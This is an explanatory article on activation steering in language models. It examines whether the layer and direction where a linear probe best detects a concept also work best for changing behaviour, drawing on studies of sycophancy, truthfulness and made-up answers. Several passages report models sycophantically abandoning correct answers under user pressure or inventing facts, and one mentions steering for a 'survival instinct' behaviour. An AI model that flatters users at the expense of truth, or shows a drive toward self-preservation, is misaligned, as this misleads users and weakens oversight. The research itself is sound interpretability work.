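# Steering a language model along one direction at one layer: the assumptions and the evidence

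## What probes, directions and layers are

Activation steering changes what a language model does by adding numbers to its internal state while it runs, without retraining it or changing the prompt. Researchers have used it to make models refuse more or less often, answer more truthfully, or stop flattering users. One common version starts with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to recognise a concept from the model's internal state. The researcher finds the layer where the probe is most accurate, often near the middle of the model, and adds the probe's direction there.

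This recipe assumes that a direction good for recognising a concept is also good for producing it, and that the best layer for recognising the concept is also the best layer for producing it. Both assumptions rest on a larger one, that a concept is a single direction. Testing any of them requires fairly exact definitions of "layer", "direction" and "probe".

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

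A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

A language model computes the scores from the text through a stack of layers. It first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and every layer then modifies that vector. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's vector to another's, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each token's vector separately. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) works mainly with Gemma-2-2B, a small open model with 26 layers, vectors of 2,304 numbers and a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B, another open model common in this literature, has 32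 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from the vector and adds the result back in:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + [what layer ℓ computes from h(ℓ − 1)]

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any point it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. The stream does no processing of its own. What one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them removes it, and the paper reports hints that some parts of a model do this. A researcher who steers the model by adding a vector at layer 10 changes the stream in the same way layer 10 does, and layer 11 receives only the sum, with no separate record of the two contributions.

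An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes for one token at one layer. A layer's depth is its number divided by the model's total number of layers, so layer 16 of 32 is at depth 0.5. Depth is useful for comparing layers across models that have different numbers of them.

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by an output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The product is the list of token scores.

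### Directions and the angles between them

A vector of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on paper, and the same arithmetic applies to a vector of 2,304 numbers, which is an arrow in a space with too many dimensions to draw. The dot product of two vectors multiplies their matching entries and adds the results. For w = (3, 4) and h = (2, 1), the dot product is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself, so w has length 5 and h has length about 2.24.

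Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle between the arrows, here 10 / (5 × 2.24) ≈ 0.89, so the angle is about 27 degrees. A cosine of 1 means the arrows point the same way, 0 means they are at a right angle, and −1 means they point in opposite ways. The lengths of the arrows don't affect the angle, so (30, 40) makes the same angle with h as (3, 4) does. A "direction" is a vector considered for where it points, and language model researchers usually also mean that pointing that way represents some concept.

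Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, unlike two random arrows on a sheet of paper, which often have a sizeable cosine. In 2,304 dimensions the cosine averages zero, and its typical size is 1/√2304 = 1/48, or about 0.02. So even a cosine of 0.1 between two directions in Gemma-2-2B is about five times what chance would typically produce.

### Reading a concept from an activation

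A linear probe computes

score = w·h + b

where h is the activation, w is a vector of weights with one entry for each number in h, and b is a constant. A positive score means "concept present" and a negative one "concept absent". With w = (3, 4) and b = −9, the activation (2, 1) scores 10 − 9 = 1. The usual way to find w and b is logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability (a score of 1 becomes 0.73) and adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labelled examples as well as possible. The vector w stands at a right angle to the boundary between "present" and "absent", and it is the direction that the recipe later adds to the model. Another way to get a direction is the difference of means, the average activation with the concept minus the average without it, and the two methods can give quite different vectors.

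Probes and directions both need labelled examples, which usually come as contrastive pairs, meaning two texts that are as alike as possible except that only one contains the concept. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) uses such pairs for sycophancy, the tendency to defer to what a user believes at the expense of the truth. In one pair, a user who claims to be a geography professor says that Bishkek is in Germany and asks where the assistant thinks it is. The sycophantic reply says Germany, and the other says Kyrgyzstan. Comparing the two texts cancels out whatever they share, ideally leaving only sycophancy.

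The Germany reply also agrees with the user, so a probe could score well on such pairs by detecting agreement of any kind rather than sycophancy in particular. Bajwa and Poesio therefore included cases where the user was right and the assistant honestly agreed, which made up 29% of their non-sycophantic examples. They did not check how well their probes separated honest agreement from sycophantic agreement, so the probes may still partly detect agreement in general.

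Every token in the text has its own activation, so researchers must also choose which tokens to use. Bajwa and Poesio use only the tokens of the assistant's reply. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) uses the second-to-last token.

Researchers test a probe on examples it did not see in training. They can measure its accuracy, but accuracy depends on the threshold chosen to separate yes from no. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require a threshold. It is the chance that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. If three sycophantic replies score 5, 3 and 1, and two candid ones score 2 and 0, there are six pairs of one sycophantic and one candid reply. The sycophantic reply scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and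 a perfect ranking gives 1.

The logit lens is a second way to read a middle layer, and it needs no training. It applies the model's output matrix to a middle layer's activation as if it came from the last layer, which gives every token a score, called a logit. This is possible because activations at every layer have the same number of entries. On sums such as "2 + 5 =", Billa found that the correct answer never had the highest score at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B. It had the highest score for 26% of the prompts at layer 21, 55% at layer 22 and 69% at layer 23.

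The logit lens can miss information that is present in the activations. At layer 18, where the lens still scored zero on those sums, a small non-linear network that Billa trained on the activations recovered the answer for 88% of prompts. On some models, the lens reveals little in most layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows that it produces nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, while a version with a learned correction works at earlier layers.

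### Adding a direction

Steering replaces the activation h at some layer ℓ with

h + αv

where v is the direction and α, the coefficient, sets how hard to push. A positive α pushes towards the concept and a negative one away from it. The change happens at every token the researcher selects, often all of those after the user's instruction, and the remaining layers then run as usual. Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, puts the extra memory for a typical model of seven billion parameters at roughly 0.02%, since all that one has to store is a single vector.

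In the two-number example, if v is w scaled to length 1, which is (0.6, 0.8), and α = 1, the activation moves from (2, 1) to (2.6, 1.8) and the probe's score rises from 1 to 6. Adding αv always raises the score by α times the length of w, for any activation in any model. A higher probe score at the edited layer is therefore no evidence that steering works. The evidence has to come from later layers, and ultimately from what the model writes.

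Coefficients from different papers are hard to compare because the vectors they multiply differ in length. Bajwa and Poesio scale each direction so that α = 1 moves the average activation without the behaviour to the same point along that direction as the average activation with it. Others use a vector of length 1 or the raw difference of means, so a coefficient of 2 means something different in their work.

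### The recipe

Put together, the procedure under examination runs as follows.

1. Collect contrastive pairs for the concept.
2. Run the model on them and record the activations at every layer.
3. Train a linear probe at each layer.
4. Pick the layer where the probe is most accurate on examples held back from training.
5. Add the probe's direction at that layer while the model generates text.
6. Try a range of coefficients and keep one that changes the behaviour without wrecking the text.
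7. Check the output for the behaviour itself, and for damage elsewhere.

*RAPTOR* (2026) calls such pipelines "probe-then-steer" and fits one logistic probe for each combination of model, layer and concept. *Stories in Space* (2026) follows step 4 almost exactly. Its steering experiments use layer 9 because the probes for all its domains performed close to their best there.

The researcher wants the steering-best layer, the one where adding the direction changes the output most. The recipe uses the probe-best layer from step 4 as a stand-in, partly because researchers can compare probes without running any steering experiments.

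### Sycophancy, from pairs to output

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, did something very close to this on two small open models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 factual questions. The model answers a question, the user says "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model answers again. One question asks whether the Stegosaurus and the T-Rex lived closer in time, or the T-Rex and humans. The model correctly says the T-Rex and humans. In the sycophantic half of the pair, it then apologises and switches to the wrong answer. In the other half, it acknowledges the doubt and keeps its answer. Gemma-3-4B went from right to wrong on 21% of all questions and stayed right on 31%.

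One study recorded activations throughout Gemma-3-4B and trained a logistic regression probe at each layer. Probes on the residual stream were already accurate in the early layers, and accuracy rose to 99.6% at layer 15, around the middle. Bajwa and Poesio found a slightly deeper peak in a different model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A difference-of-means probe detected sycophancy best at layer 19 of 32, a relative depth of 0.59, with an AUROC of 0.940.

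The next step is to add the vector or, as here, subtract it, because the aim is less sycophancy. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) gives a successful example. It applied a difference-of-means vector for sycophancy at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B, in a conversation about eating only dessert. The model called this a great idea with a coefficient of 2, but with −2 it declined to recommend the diet and brought up sugar and fat.

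Genadi and colleagues edited the residual stream using a range of coefficients. The edits changed what the model wrote, but larger coefficients did not reliably produce larger effects, and the text often got worse.

Genadi and colleagues measured the share of initially correct answers that flipped to wrong after the user's challenge, with another language model grading the answers. For Gemma-3-4B, the rate was 40.7% before steering and 41.2% after steering the residual stream with a probe direction. A probe could tell the two kinds of reply apart almost perfectly, but steering along its direction did not reduce the flipping. Accuracy on second answers did rise, from 42.6% to 46.9%, so the edit had some effect. On Llama-3.2-3B, the flip rate fell from 51.7% to 44.2%, but random vectors added to the MLP or attention outputs lowered it about as much, to 44.7% and 42.7%. Probe directions worked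 much better when applied to selected attention heads, with flip rates of 34.4% and 25.0%, so the weaker results seem to be due at least partly to where the edit was made.

A plain instruction is another useful control. Telling the model to stay truthful left Gemma-3-4B at 40.7% and lowered Llama-3.2-3B to 37.5%, a larger drop than residual steering produced. Wu (2025) compared steering and prompting more broadly on the AxBench benchmark and reported that steering methods still performed worse than prompting.

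The measure can also be misleading. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested sycophancy vectors on 300 multiple-choice items, including 100 where the sycophantic answer was to disagree. Under strong steering, the model leaned towards "Agree" on almost any item, so its score on those 100 fell even though its free-form replies were strongly sycophantic. Someone who saw only the multiple-choice results would have underestimated the effect and missed that the vector pushed the model towards agreement in general.

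Scoring only the target behaviour can overstate how well steering works, because the replies may also become less coherent. Bajwa and Poesio had a second model rate each steered reply from 1 to 10 for sycophancy and for coherence. On arithmetic questions, adding a difference-of-means direction at five neighbouring layers with a coefficient of 1 raised the sycophancy rating from about 1 to 9.42. Coherence was 4.17 at that coefficient and 1.00 at a coefficient of 2.

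## Why one middle layer is chosen where the probe reads best

The argument for steering at the layer where a linear probe reads best is that later layers take in the residual stream much as the probe does. An attention head or an MLP first multiplies the stream by a weight matrix, which means taking many dot products with it, while a probe takes a single dot product. So if a probe can detect sycophancy at layer 15, later layers could detect it in the same way, and pushing the activation along the probe's direction should affect them much as a truly sycophantic reply would.

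At the layer where the probe is most accurate, activations with and without the concept overlap least, so the direction found there should contain the least of anything else. The residual stream carries the added vector forward to every later layer, so steering at one layer should be enough. Choosing the layer this way also takes little compute because it requires no steering experiments.

This argument depends on four assumptions:

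1. The concept is one direction in activation space.
2. The direction that reads the concept also changes it.
3. The layer where a probe reads the concept best is the layer where an edit changes the model best.
4. A change at one layer carries through to the output.

High probe accuracy shows that information is present in a form that is easy to read, but the model may not use it. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) counts an accurate probe as evidence that a feature is a direction, and successful steering as stronger evidence because it shows that the model uses the feature. The paper's method, Activation Addition, takes the difference between the activations for two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and adds it to the model's activations as it runs. With that vector added, a model completed "I hate you because" with "you are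 so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

### The linear representation hypothesis

Assumptions 1 and 2 usually rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent concepts as directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, in which some features are approximately directions, from a strong version, in which all or the vast majority are. The recipe needs only the weak version, as long as the steered concept is one of those features.

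Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, gave the hypothesis a precise form. They noticed that researchers had used "linear" in at least three senses:

- Subspace: word pairs that differ only in the concept, such as king and queen or man and woman, differ along a common direction.
- Measurement: a linear probe can read the concept.
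- Intervention: adding a vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

Assumption 2 is that a direction good for measurement is also good for intervention. Park and colleagues proved that the two are connected, but less directly than the recipe assumes.

Here, a concept means something that can vary while everything else stays fixed. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary regardless of the other's value. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because an English word can't become both French and Russian at once.

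The proof concerns the very end of the model, where the final activation h meets the output matrix. Write u(queen) for the row of that matrix that belongs to the token "queen". The token's score is h·u(queen). The function that turns scores into probabilities, the softmax, makes the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities equal to the difference between the two scores:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h·u(queen) − h·u(king) = h·(u(queen) − u(king))

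Suppose u(queen) − u(king), u(woman) − u(man) and all other such differences point in the same direction, r. Then the log-ratio for each pair is a positive number times h·r. A logistic regression probe computes a score of the same form, so a probe with weights r reads gender from the activation h.

A trained probe may find a different direction because it uses anything in its training data that correlates with the concept. If the French texts in the data were mostly about men, a probe for French could partly detect gender. The word pairs avoid this problem, and Park and colleagues suggest viewing r as an ideal version of a probe's direction.

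### From a reading direction to a steering direction

Adding a vector s to h changes the log-ratio of "queen" to "king" by a positive multiple of s·r. The log-ratio for any other concept changes by a positive multiple of the dot product of s with that concept's reading direction. A clean steering vector must therefore have a positive dot product with r and a zero dot product with the reading direction of every separable concept.

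These conditions don't require s to equal r. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and (2, 1) reads gender while (1, 2) reads capitalisation, the difference between "king" and "King". Adding (2, 1) to an activation raises the gender score by 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, but also raises the capitalisation score by 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. Adding (2, −1) raises the gender score by 3 and doesn't change the capitalisation score. The cosine between (2, 1) and (2, −1) is 0.6, so the vector that reads gender and the vector that changes it without changing capitalisation are about 53 degrees apart.

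With thousands of concepts, nobody can list all the reading directions that s has to avoid. Park and colleagues get around this by using the vocabulary. They assume that if one draws a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. From this and some technical conditions they arrive at

s = Cov(u)⁻¹ r

where Cov(u) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, a table of how strongly each pair of entries varies together across all tokens. In the example, a covariance matrix with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5) turns (2, 1) into (2/3, −1/3), which points the same way as (2, −1).

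The formula measures angles by a different rule. An inner product is any rule that defines lengths and angles as the dot product does, and Park and colleagues call theirs a causal inner product because it puts separable concepts at right angles. They also show why the ordinary dot product isn't automatically the right rule. If every output vector is multiplied by an invertible matrix A, and every final activation by the inverse of A's transpose, all the token scores stay the same but the angles between concepts change. Training depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't determine which set of angles is right. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) starts from this change of coordinates. With a suitable A, reading and steering vectors coincide and the ordinary dot product becomes the correct rule.

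The cosine between two concept directions therefore has no fixed meaning until someone chooses an inner product. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) accordingly treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses, "distinguished by which representations they treat as the same". Even the theory behind the causal inner product leaves one number per dimension to choose, or 4,096 in LLaMA-2 7B. Park and colleagues set them all to 1 and acknowledged that they had no principle for doing so.

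A test of the theory on LLaMA-2 7B used 27 concepts, most of them grammatical, such as singular and plural. For all but one, the word pairs lined up with a common direction much better than random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, as in "bus" and "seats".

The steering test used 15 prompts whose expected next word is "king". Adding the gender vector s raised the odds of "queen" relative to "king" and left the odds of "King" relative to "king" almost unchanged. After "Long live the", a coefficient of 0.4 made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely word became "woman", followed by "queen".

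### What the ordinary dot product costs

The recipe adds the probe's own direction, which is the right choice only if the ordinary dot product is already a causal inner product. This is nearly true in LLaMA-2, where Park and colleagues were surprised to find most separable concepts close to right angles under the ordinary dot product, although the direction from common to rare words overlapped with many unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, angles under the ordinary dot product did not reflect meaning, but angles under the causal inner product still did. They suggest this may be because Gemma uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and to score them at the end.

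Under the theory, adding r itself still pushes the concept the right way, because r·r is always positive, though it also affects other concepts. So the theory doesn't explain why a direction can read a concept almost perfectly but barely change the behaviour when added, which is what Genadi and colleagues found for sycophancy in the residual stream of Gemma-3-4B. Either the trained probe's direction was far from the ideal one, or something about the middle layers breaks the link between reading a concept and steering it.

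Some of the evidence for the theory is also weaker than it looks. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the right angles occur practically everywhere, even where they should not. This is plausible, since random directions in thousands of dimensions are close to perpendicular. The steering results with "king" and "queen" are better evidence because they show a change in the output.

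In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a space of d dimensions has room for at most d directions at right angles to one another, whichever inner product is chosen. If a model with 4,096 numbers per vector represents more than 4,096 independent concepts, some of their directions must overlap, and steering one concept will disturb others. They still treat each concept as a fixed direction, but they drop the assumption that all these directions are at right angles.

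The larger gap is that Park and colleagues explicitly exclude the activations of intermediate layers, where the recipe steers. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) derive a similar formula for those layers in *FishBack*. Their steering vector is proportional to G⁻¹q, where q is the direction at the edited layer that raises the concept's output score fastest, and G measures how far a small step in each direction shifts the next-token probabilities. G⁻¹ corrects a reading direction, as Cov(u)⁻¹ does in s = Cov(u)⁻¹r. Widely used steering methods omit this matrix and so treat steps of equal length as equally disruptive, whatever their direction.

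Wang and colleagues tested this on three changes of verb form, such as "run" to "runs", comparing edits that changed the verb form by the same amount. Without the matrix, the edits disturbed unrelated tokens more, by a median factor of 1.30 in GPT-2 Small, 1.79 in Llama-3-8B and 2.45 in Qwen3-8B. The uncorrected direction therefore works for these concepts, but with more side effects. Verb forms are much simpler than sycophancy, and the uncorrected method in this comparison has an advantage that the recipe lacks, because the direction q reflects everything the later layers do, whereas a probe trained at a middle layer contains no information about them.

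### Why the middle

This mathematics doesn't determine which layer to use. In the usual account, early layers process words, middle layers represent abstract content, and late layers predict the next token.

The architecture largely explains why the first and last layers are less suitable for steering. At the start, a token's residual stream contains little beyond the token itself, so it can't yet represent something like a user's mistaken belief. At the end, the output matrix turns the stream directly into token scores, and no layers remain to develop a change into a different line of thought. Concepts such as honesty or refusal, which depend on a whole passage and can be expressed in many different words, are therefore left to the middle layers.

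In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations for their contrastive pairs in two dimensions at each layer. In Llama 2 7B, the refusal examples separated suddenly between layers 9 and 10, and for the behaviours in general the separation appeared about a third of the way through the model. They then took the vector from layer 13 and added it at other layers. It still worked, and at some earlier layers it worked better than at layer 13, but the effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They tentatively suggest that the model has by then used the information for further processing, so changing it comes too late.

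If they are right, steering has to change a behaviour in this model before the halfway point or shortly after it. But the same experiments give a reason to doubt assumption 3. The vectors from different layers resemble one another more consistently in the second half of the model, which Panickssery and colleagues take as a sign that the representation has settled. So a concept could still be easy to read at layers where steering no longer works.

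Other searches for the best layer to steer also tend to end near the middle, though not always at the same depth. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) found that the best layer was 15 in Llama 3 8B, a fraction 0.47 of the way through the model, and 29 of 80 in the 70B version, a fraction of 0.36. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found the best depths between about 0.35 and 0.52 in Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, but between 0.63 and 0.70 in Qwen2.5. The best layer in Llama 2 also varied slightly with the behaviour. It was 11 for survival instinct, 12 for sycophancy and 13 for the other five behaviours.

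For some concepts, steering works best well outside this range. Turner and colleagues state that the middle layers are the most effective, but their vector for the topic of weddings had its strongest effect at layer 6 of GPT-2-XL's 48 layers. Steering there made more than 90% of completions mention weddings, against about 2% without steering, and the vector had an effect even at the first layer. Billa calls the middle layer the standard heuristic, but found that steering there had no effect on factual answers in Gemma-2-2B and that only late layers worked.

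Both exceptions are compatible with the account of stages, because a topic like weddings is close to the words themselves and a one-token factual answer is close to the output. But the experiments used different models and measures, so the type of concept may not fully explain the exceptions. Someone steering a new concept can't assume that a middle layer is the right choice just because it was for refusal.

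### One layer out of 32

Steering at a single layer also leaves far fewer options to test. A model with 32 layers has 32 options for a single-layer edit. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) allows edits at any subset of the 32 layers, which gives 2³² options, or about 4.3 billion. If each test took a minute and used the same coefficient, testing each layer alone would take about half an hour, and testing every subset would take more than 8,000 years.

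*PERSONA* (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards ten personality traits at layers 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, one layer at a time, with a coefficient of 1 throughout. Layer 20 of 28 gave the highest average score for expressing the traits, 71.4 out of 100, and was best for eight of the ten. *PERSONA* acknowledges that personality is spread over many layers but argues that steering at one well-chosen layer is enough for effective control and takes little computation. The experiment didn't test steering at several layers together, so it doesn't show how much that would have added.

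There are too many subsets of layers to test them all, but a researcher can rank the layers individually and edit the best few. With only 32 single layers, a researcher can also test each one by steering. The number of subsets is therefore a reason to edit one layer, but not to choose that layer by probe accuracy, although probing still takes less compute than steering.

### How the founding papers chose where to steer

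Choosing by probe accuracy goes back to *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023). The paper started from a gap of about 40 percentage points in LLaMA-7B between a probe's accuracy in telling true answers from false ones and the model's accuracy in answering. The model seemed to contain information that its answers did not reflect.

Li and colleagues trained a separate probe on the output of every attention head instead of looking for a best layer. Many of these probes did no better than guessing, while the best, for a head in layer 14, reached 83.3% accuracy. The researchers then edited the 48 heads with the most accurate probes, whatever their layer. In their main experiments, they added the difference of means instead of the probes' own directions because it had worked better.

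Li and colleagues scored the model by multiplying truthfulness by informativeness, so that it couldn't do well by always declining to comment. The score rose from 30.5% to 42.3% when they edited the 48 selected heads, but only to 35.4% when they edited all of them. This supports using probes to decide where to intervene, but it gives only limited support to assumption 3, because they did not compare their 48 heads with 48 chosen at random or with 48 chosen by the effect of steering them. Part of the benefit may have come from editing fewer heads.

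Turner and colleagues, who published Activation Addition two months later, chose the layer by grid search rather than with a probe. They tried combinations of settings, usually layers 6 to 24 and coefficients from 3 to 20, and kept one that worked. *Representation Engineering* (2023) then divided the field into "reading" and "control", and presented a better understanding of representations as a foundation for better control. That is the general idea behind the recipe, but it doesn't imply that the best layer for reading is also the best layer for control.

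In Contrastive Activation Addition, from the end of 2023, Panickssery and colleagues chose the layer by how much steering there changed the model's behaviour. They added and subtracted each vector at every layer and measured the change on 50 held-out multiple-choice questions per behaviour. The largest effects were at layer 13 and its neighbours in the 7B model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model. They used how well the activations separated to judge whether a dataset was likely to produce a good vector, not to choose the layer.

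Searching by behaviour can also favour the wrong layer. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* used the same multiplier at every layer, but the norm of the residual stream grows through the model, so different layers may need different strengths. Panickssery and colleagues warn that this could have skewed which layer looked best. *How Far Can You Steer?* addresses the problem by expressing the strength of each edit relative to the scale of the residual stream.

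Persona Vectors (2025), a method for controlling character traits such as "evil", also chooses its layer by steering. It computes a difference of means at each layer and, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), keeps the one with the strongest steering effect.

Researchers still use probe accuracy alongside these searches. In *Stories in Space*, Bajwa and Poesio credit Inference-Time Intervention with the idea of using probes to locate a behaviour, and they picked their detection layer by AUROC. They chose the steering layers separately and found that the best layer for steering can come well before the best layer for detection.

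## Finding the direction: classifier weights or difference of means

The recipe steers with a probe's weights rather than the difference of means, so it depends on assumption 2, that the direction used to detect a concept can also be used to change it. This assumption can fail even with unlimited data and two-dimensional activations, because a classifier can improve its accuracy by cancelling noise unrelated to the concept.

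### Why an accurate probe can point away from the concept

Suppose the activations with the concept form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud around an average μ₊, and those without it form a cloud around μ₋. Both clouds have the same covariance matrix Σ, which here describes how the numbers in an activation vary together. The best classifier compares how probable an activation h is under each cloud. The logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is

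½(h − μ₋)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₋) − ½(h − μ₊)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₊)

where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that each product comes out as a single number. Both halves contain the term ½hᵀΣ⁻¹h, which cancels because the clouds share the same Σ. The remainder has the form w·h + b, with

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

The best possible classifier is therefore a linear probe, and logistic regression approaches it as the amount of data grows. But its weights point along the mean difference only in special cases, such as when all the numbers vary equally and independently.

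Suppose a concept raises the first of two numbers by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so the mean difference is (1, 0). If both numbers have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the covariance matrix Σ has rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), and Σ⁻¹(1, 0) is (5.26, −4.74). Scaled to length 1, this is (0.74, −0.67), which is 42 degrees away from the mean difference.

The second number alone contains no information about the concept, but it shares most of the first number's noise, so subtracting some of the second from the first removes much of that noise. The centres of the clouds are 1 standard deviation apart along the mean difference and 2.29 standard deviations apart along the classifier's direction. This ratio of gap to spread is the discriminability index, or d′. With the threshold halfway between the centres, a classifier that uses the mean difference is right 69% of the time, and the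 best classifier is right 87% of the time.

For steering, the ranking reverses. Adding (1, 0) moves the cloud without the concept exactly onto the cloud with it. Raising the probe's score by the same amount along the probe's own direction requires adding (0.55, −0.50). This moves the first number only 55% of the way and lowers the second by half a standard deviation, although the concept doesn't affect the second number. The two edits can have different effects on later layers. If those layers use the first number, the probe's direction gives them about half the intended change. If they use the second number for something else, the probe's edit disturbs that as well.

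This problem came up earlier in neuroscience. In *On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) warned that a classifier can give a large weight to a brain sensor only to cancel noise, even if the sensor doesn't pick up the signal of interest. They distinguished a filter, which extracts a signal from the measurements, from a pattern, which shows how the signal appears in them. Multiplying the filter by the covariance of the data gives the pattern. In the example, Σ(0.74, −0.67) = (0.14, 0), which points the same way as the mean difference.

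A probe's weights are a filter, used to read a concept from the activations, while steering needs something closer to a pattern, which describes how the activations change with the concept. A matrix computed from the activations converts the filter into the pattern. Park and colleagues' formula for the end of the model also uses a matrix to relate the reading direction to the steering direction, but they compute theirs from the output vectors.

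Rescaling activations before training a probe can make the mismatch worse. Researchers often rescale every number in the activations to the same variance, fit the probe, then divide each weight by the original standard deviation to return to the model's own units. Jiang (2026, *Refit the Probe*) points out that this gives extra weight to numbers that barely vary. In one of Jiang's models, the activations varied no more along the resulting direction than along a random one.

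### What the difference of means fixes, and what it leaves in

In early experiments on truthfulness, including Li and colleagues' for Inference-Time Intervention, the difference of means worked better for steering than probe weights. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes on simple true and false statements, then shifted the model's activations along each probe's direction. Shifting along the difference of means had more effect on whether the model judged a statement true or false than shifting along logistic regression weights, even though the two probes classified about equally well. Bajwa and Poesio have since compared ways of estimating the direction across three behaviours.

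The Gaussian example explains this advantage, but it assumes that the two groups differ only in the concept. With real texts, the difference of means includes everything that differs on average between the two sets.

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested how much this matters for a sycophancy vector in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A user states an opinion in one conversation and the opposite opinion in another, each time asking whether the model agrees. If the model agrees both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats, it is probably deferring to the user. To make the model less sycophantic, Buchan took the average activation before disagreeing answers, subtracted the average before agreeing ones, and added the result at layer 8.

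On topics where the model had agreed with both sides, its agreement rate started at 93% and fell by 89% of that value. Its agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, started at 96% and fell by 14%. Testing only the false side of each factual topic would have hidden this second drop, because the model already rejected nearly all the false statements and its agreement with them could hardly fall further.

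The vector therefore reduces agreement in general, although it reduces sycophantic agreement much more. Buchan could predict the size of the effect on a topic from the lower of the model's two agreement rates, with a correlation of 0.88 on the original 25 topics and 0.84 on 12 new ones. This may be because the model's agreement on matters of taste is easily reversed.

At layer 8, activations before sycophantic agreement varied along largely different directions from those before factual agreement. The similarity between the two sets of directions was 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.32 for random splits of the same data. But the steering vector overlapped equally with both sets, because the contrast used to compute it had put both kinds of agreement on the same side. Contrasting sycophantic agreement with factual agreement might produce a more specific vector.

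### Detecting made-up places without refusing to describe them

Buchan's vector at least pushed the target behaviour the right way. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found a mean difference that separated two groups perfectly but pushed the behaviour the wrong way.

They asked Gemma 2-2B-it 50 questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 similar questions about real things. The model invented answers to about 70% of the questions about nonexistent things. Yet from layer 5 onwards, a logistic regression probe separated the two sets with an AUROC of 1.000, and so did the output of a single attention head in layer 9.

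Part of this task may be easy, because the length of the name's input vector, before the model has computed anything, separated fake names from real ones with 83% accuracy. This is presumably because invented names consist of unusual tokens. Galeone and colleagues respond that the attention head also separated obscure real places from famous ones, with an AUROC of 0.993. This suggests that the signal reflects how familiar a name is to the model, though obscure names may also have unusual tokens.

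The difference of means between fake and real questions also separated the two groups perfectly. Adding this direction made the model refuse less often and invent more. The direction's cosine with a direction for refusal was −0.06.

The paper's best-known figure is a cosine of 0.12 between the detection and refusal directions. Galeone and colleagues built both directions by hand from the rows of the output matrix, without using the probe. For detection, they averaged the rows for cautious first words ("I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It", "This") and subtracted the average for confident ones ("The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo", "1"). For refusal, they used "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I", minus "The", "Yes", "is" and "It".

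These lists share three words. "I" has a positive sign in both directions, "The" has a negative sign in both, and "It" has opposite signs. If the rows for different words were equally long and at right angles to each other, the shared words alone would produce a cosine of 0.11. Real rows aren't at right angles, so this is a rough calculation, but it suggests that much of the 0.12 could come from the choice of words.

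The same caution applies to the replications. Galeone and colleagues found cosines between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models from three families, and nearly equal values in Gemma before and after instruction tuning (0.1197 and 0.1200). They take this consistency as a sign that pretraining sets the geometry. But they used the same word lists every time, so we should expect some consistency.

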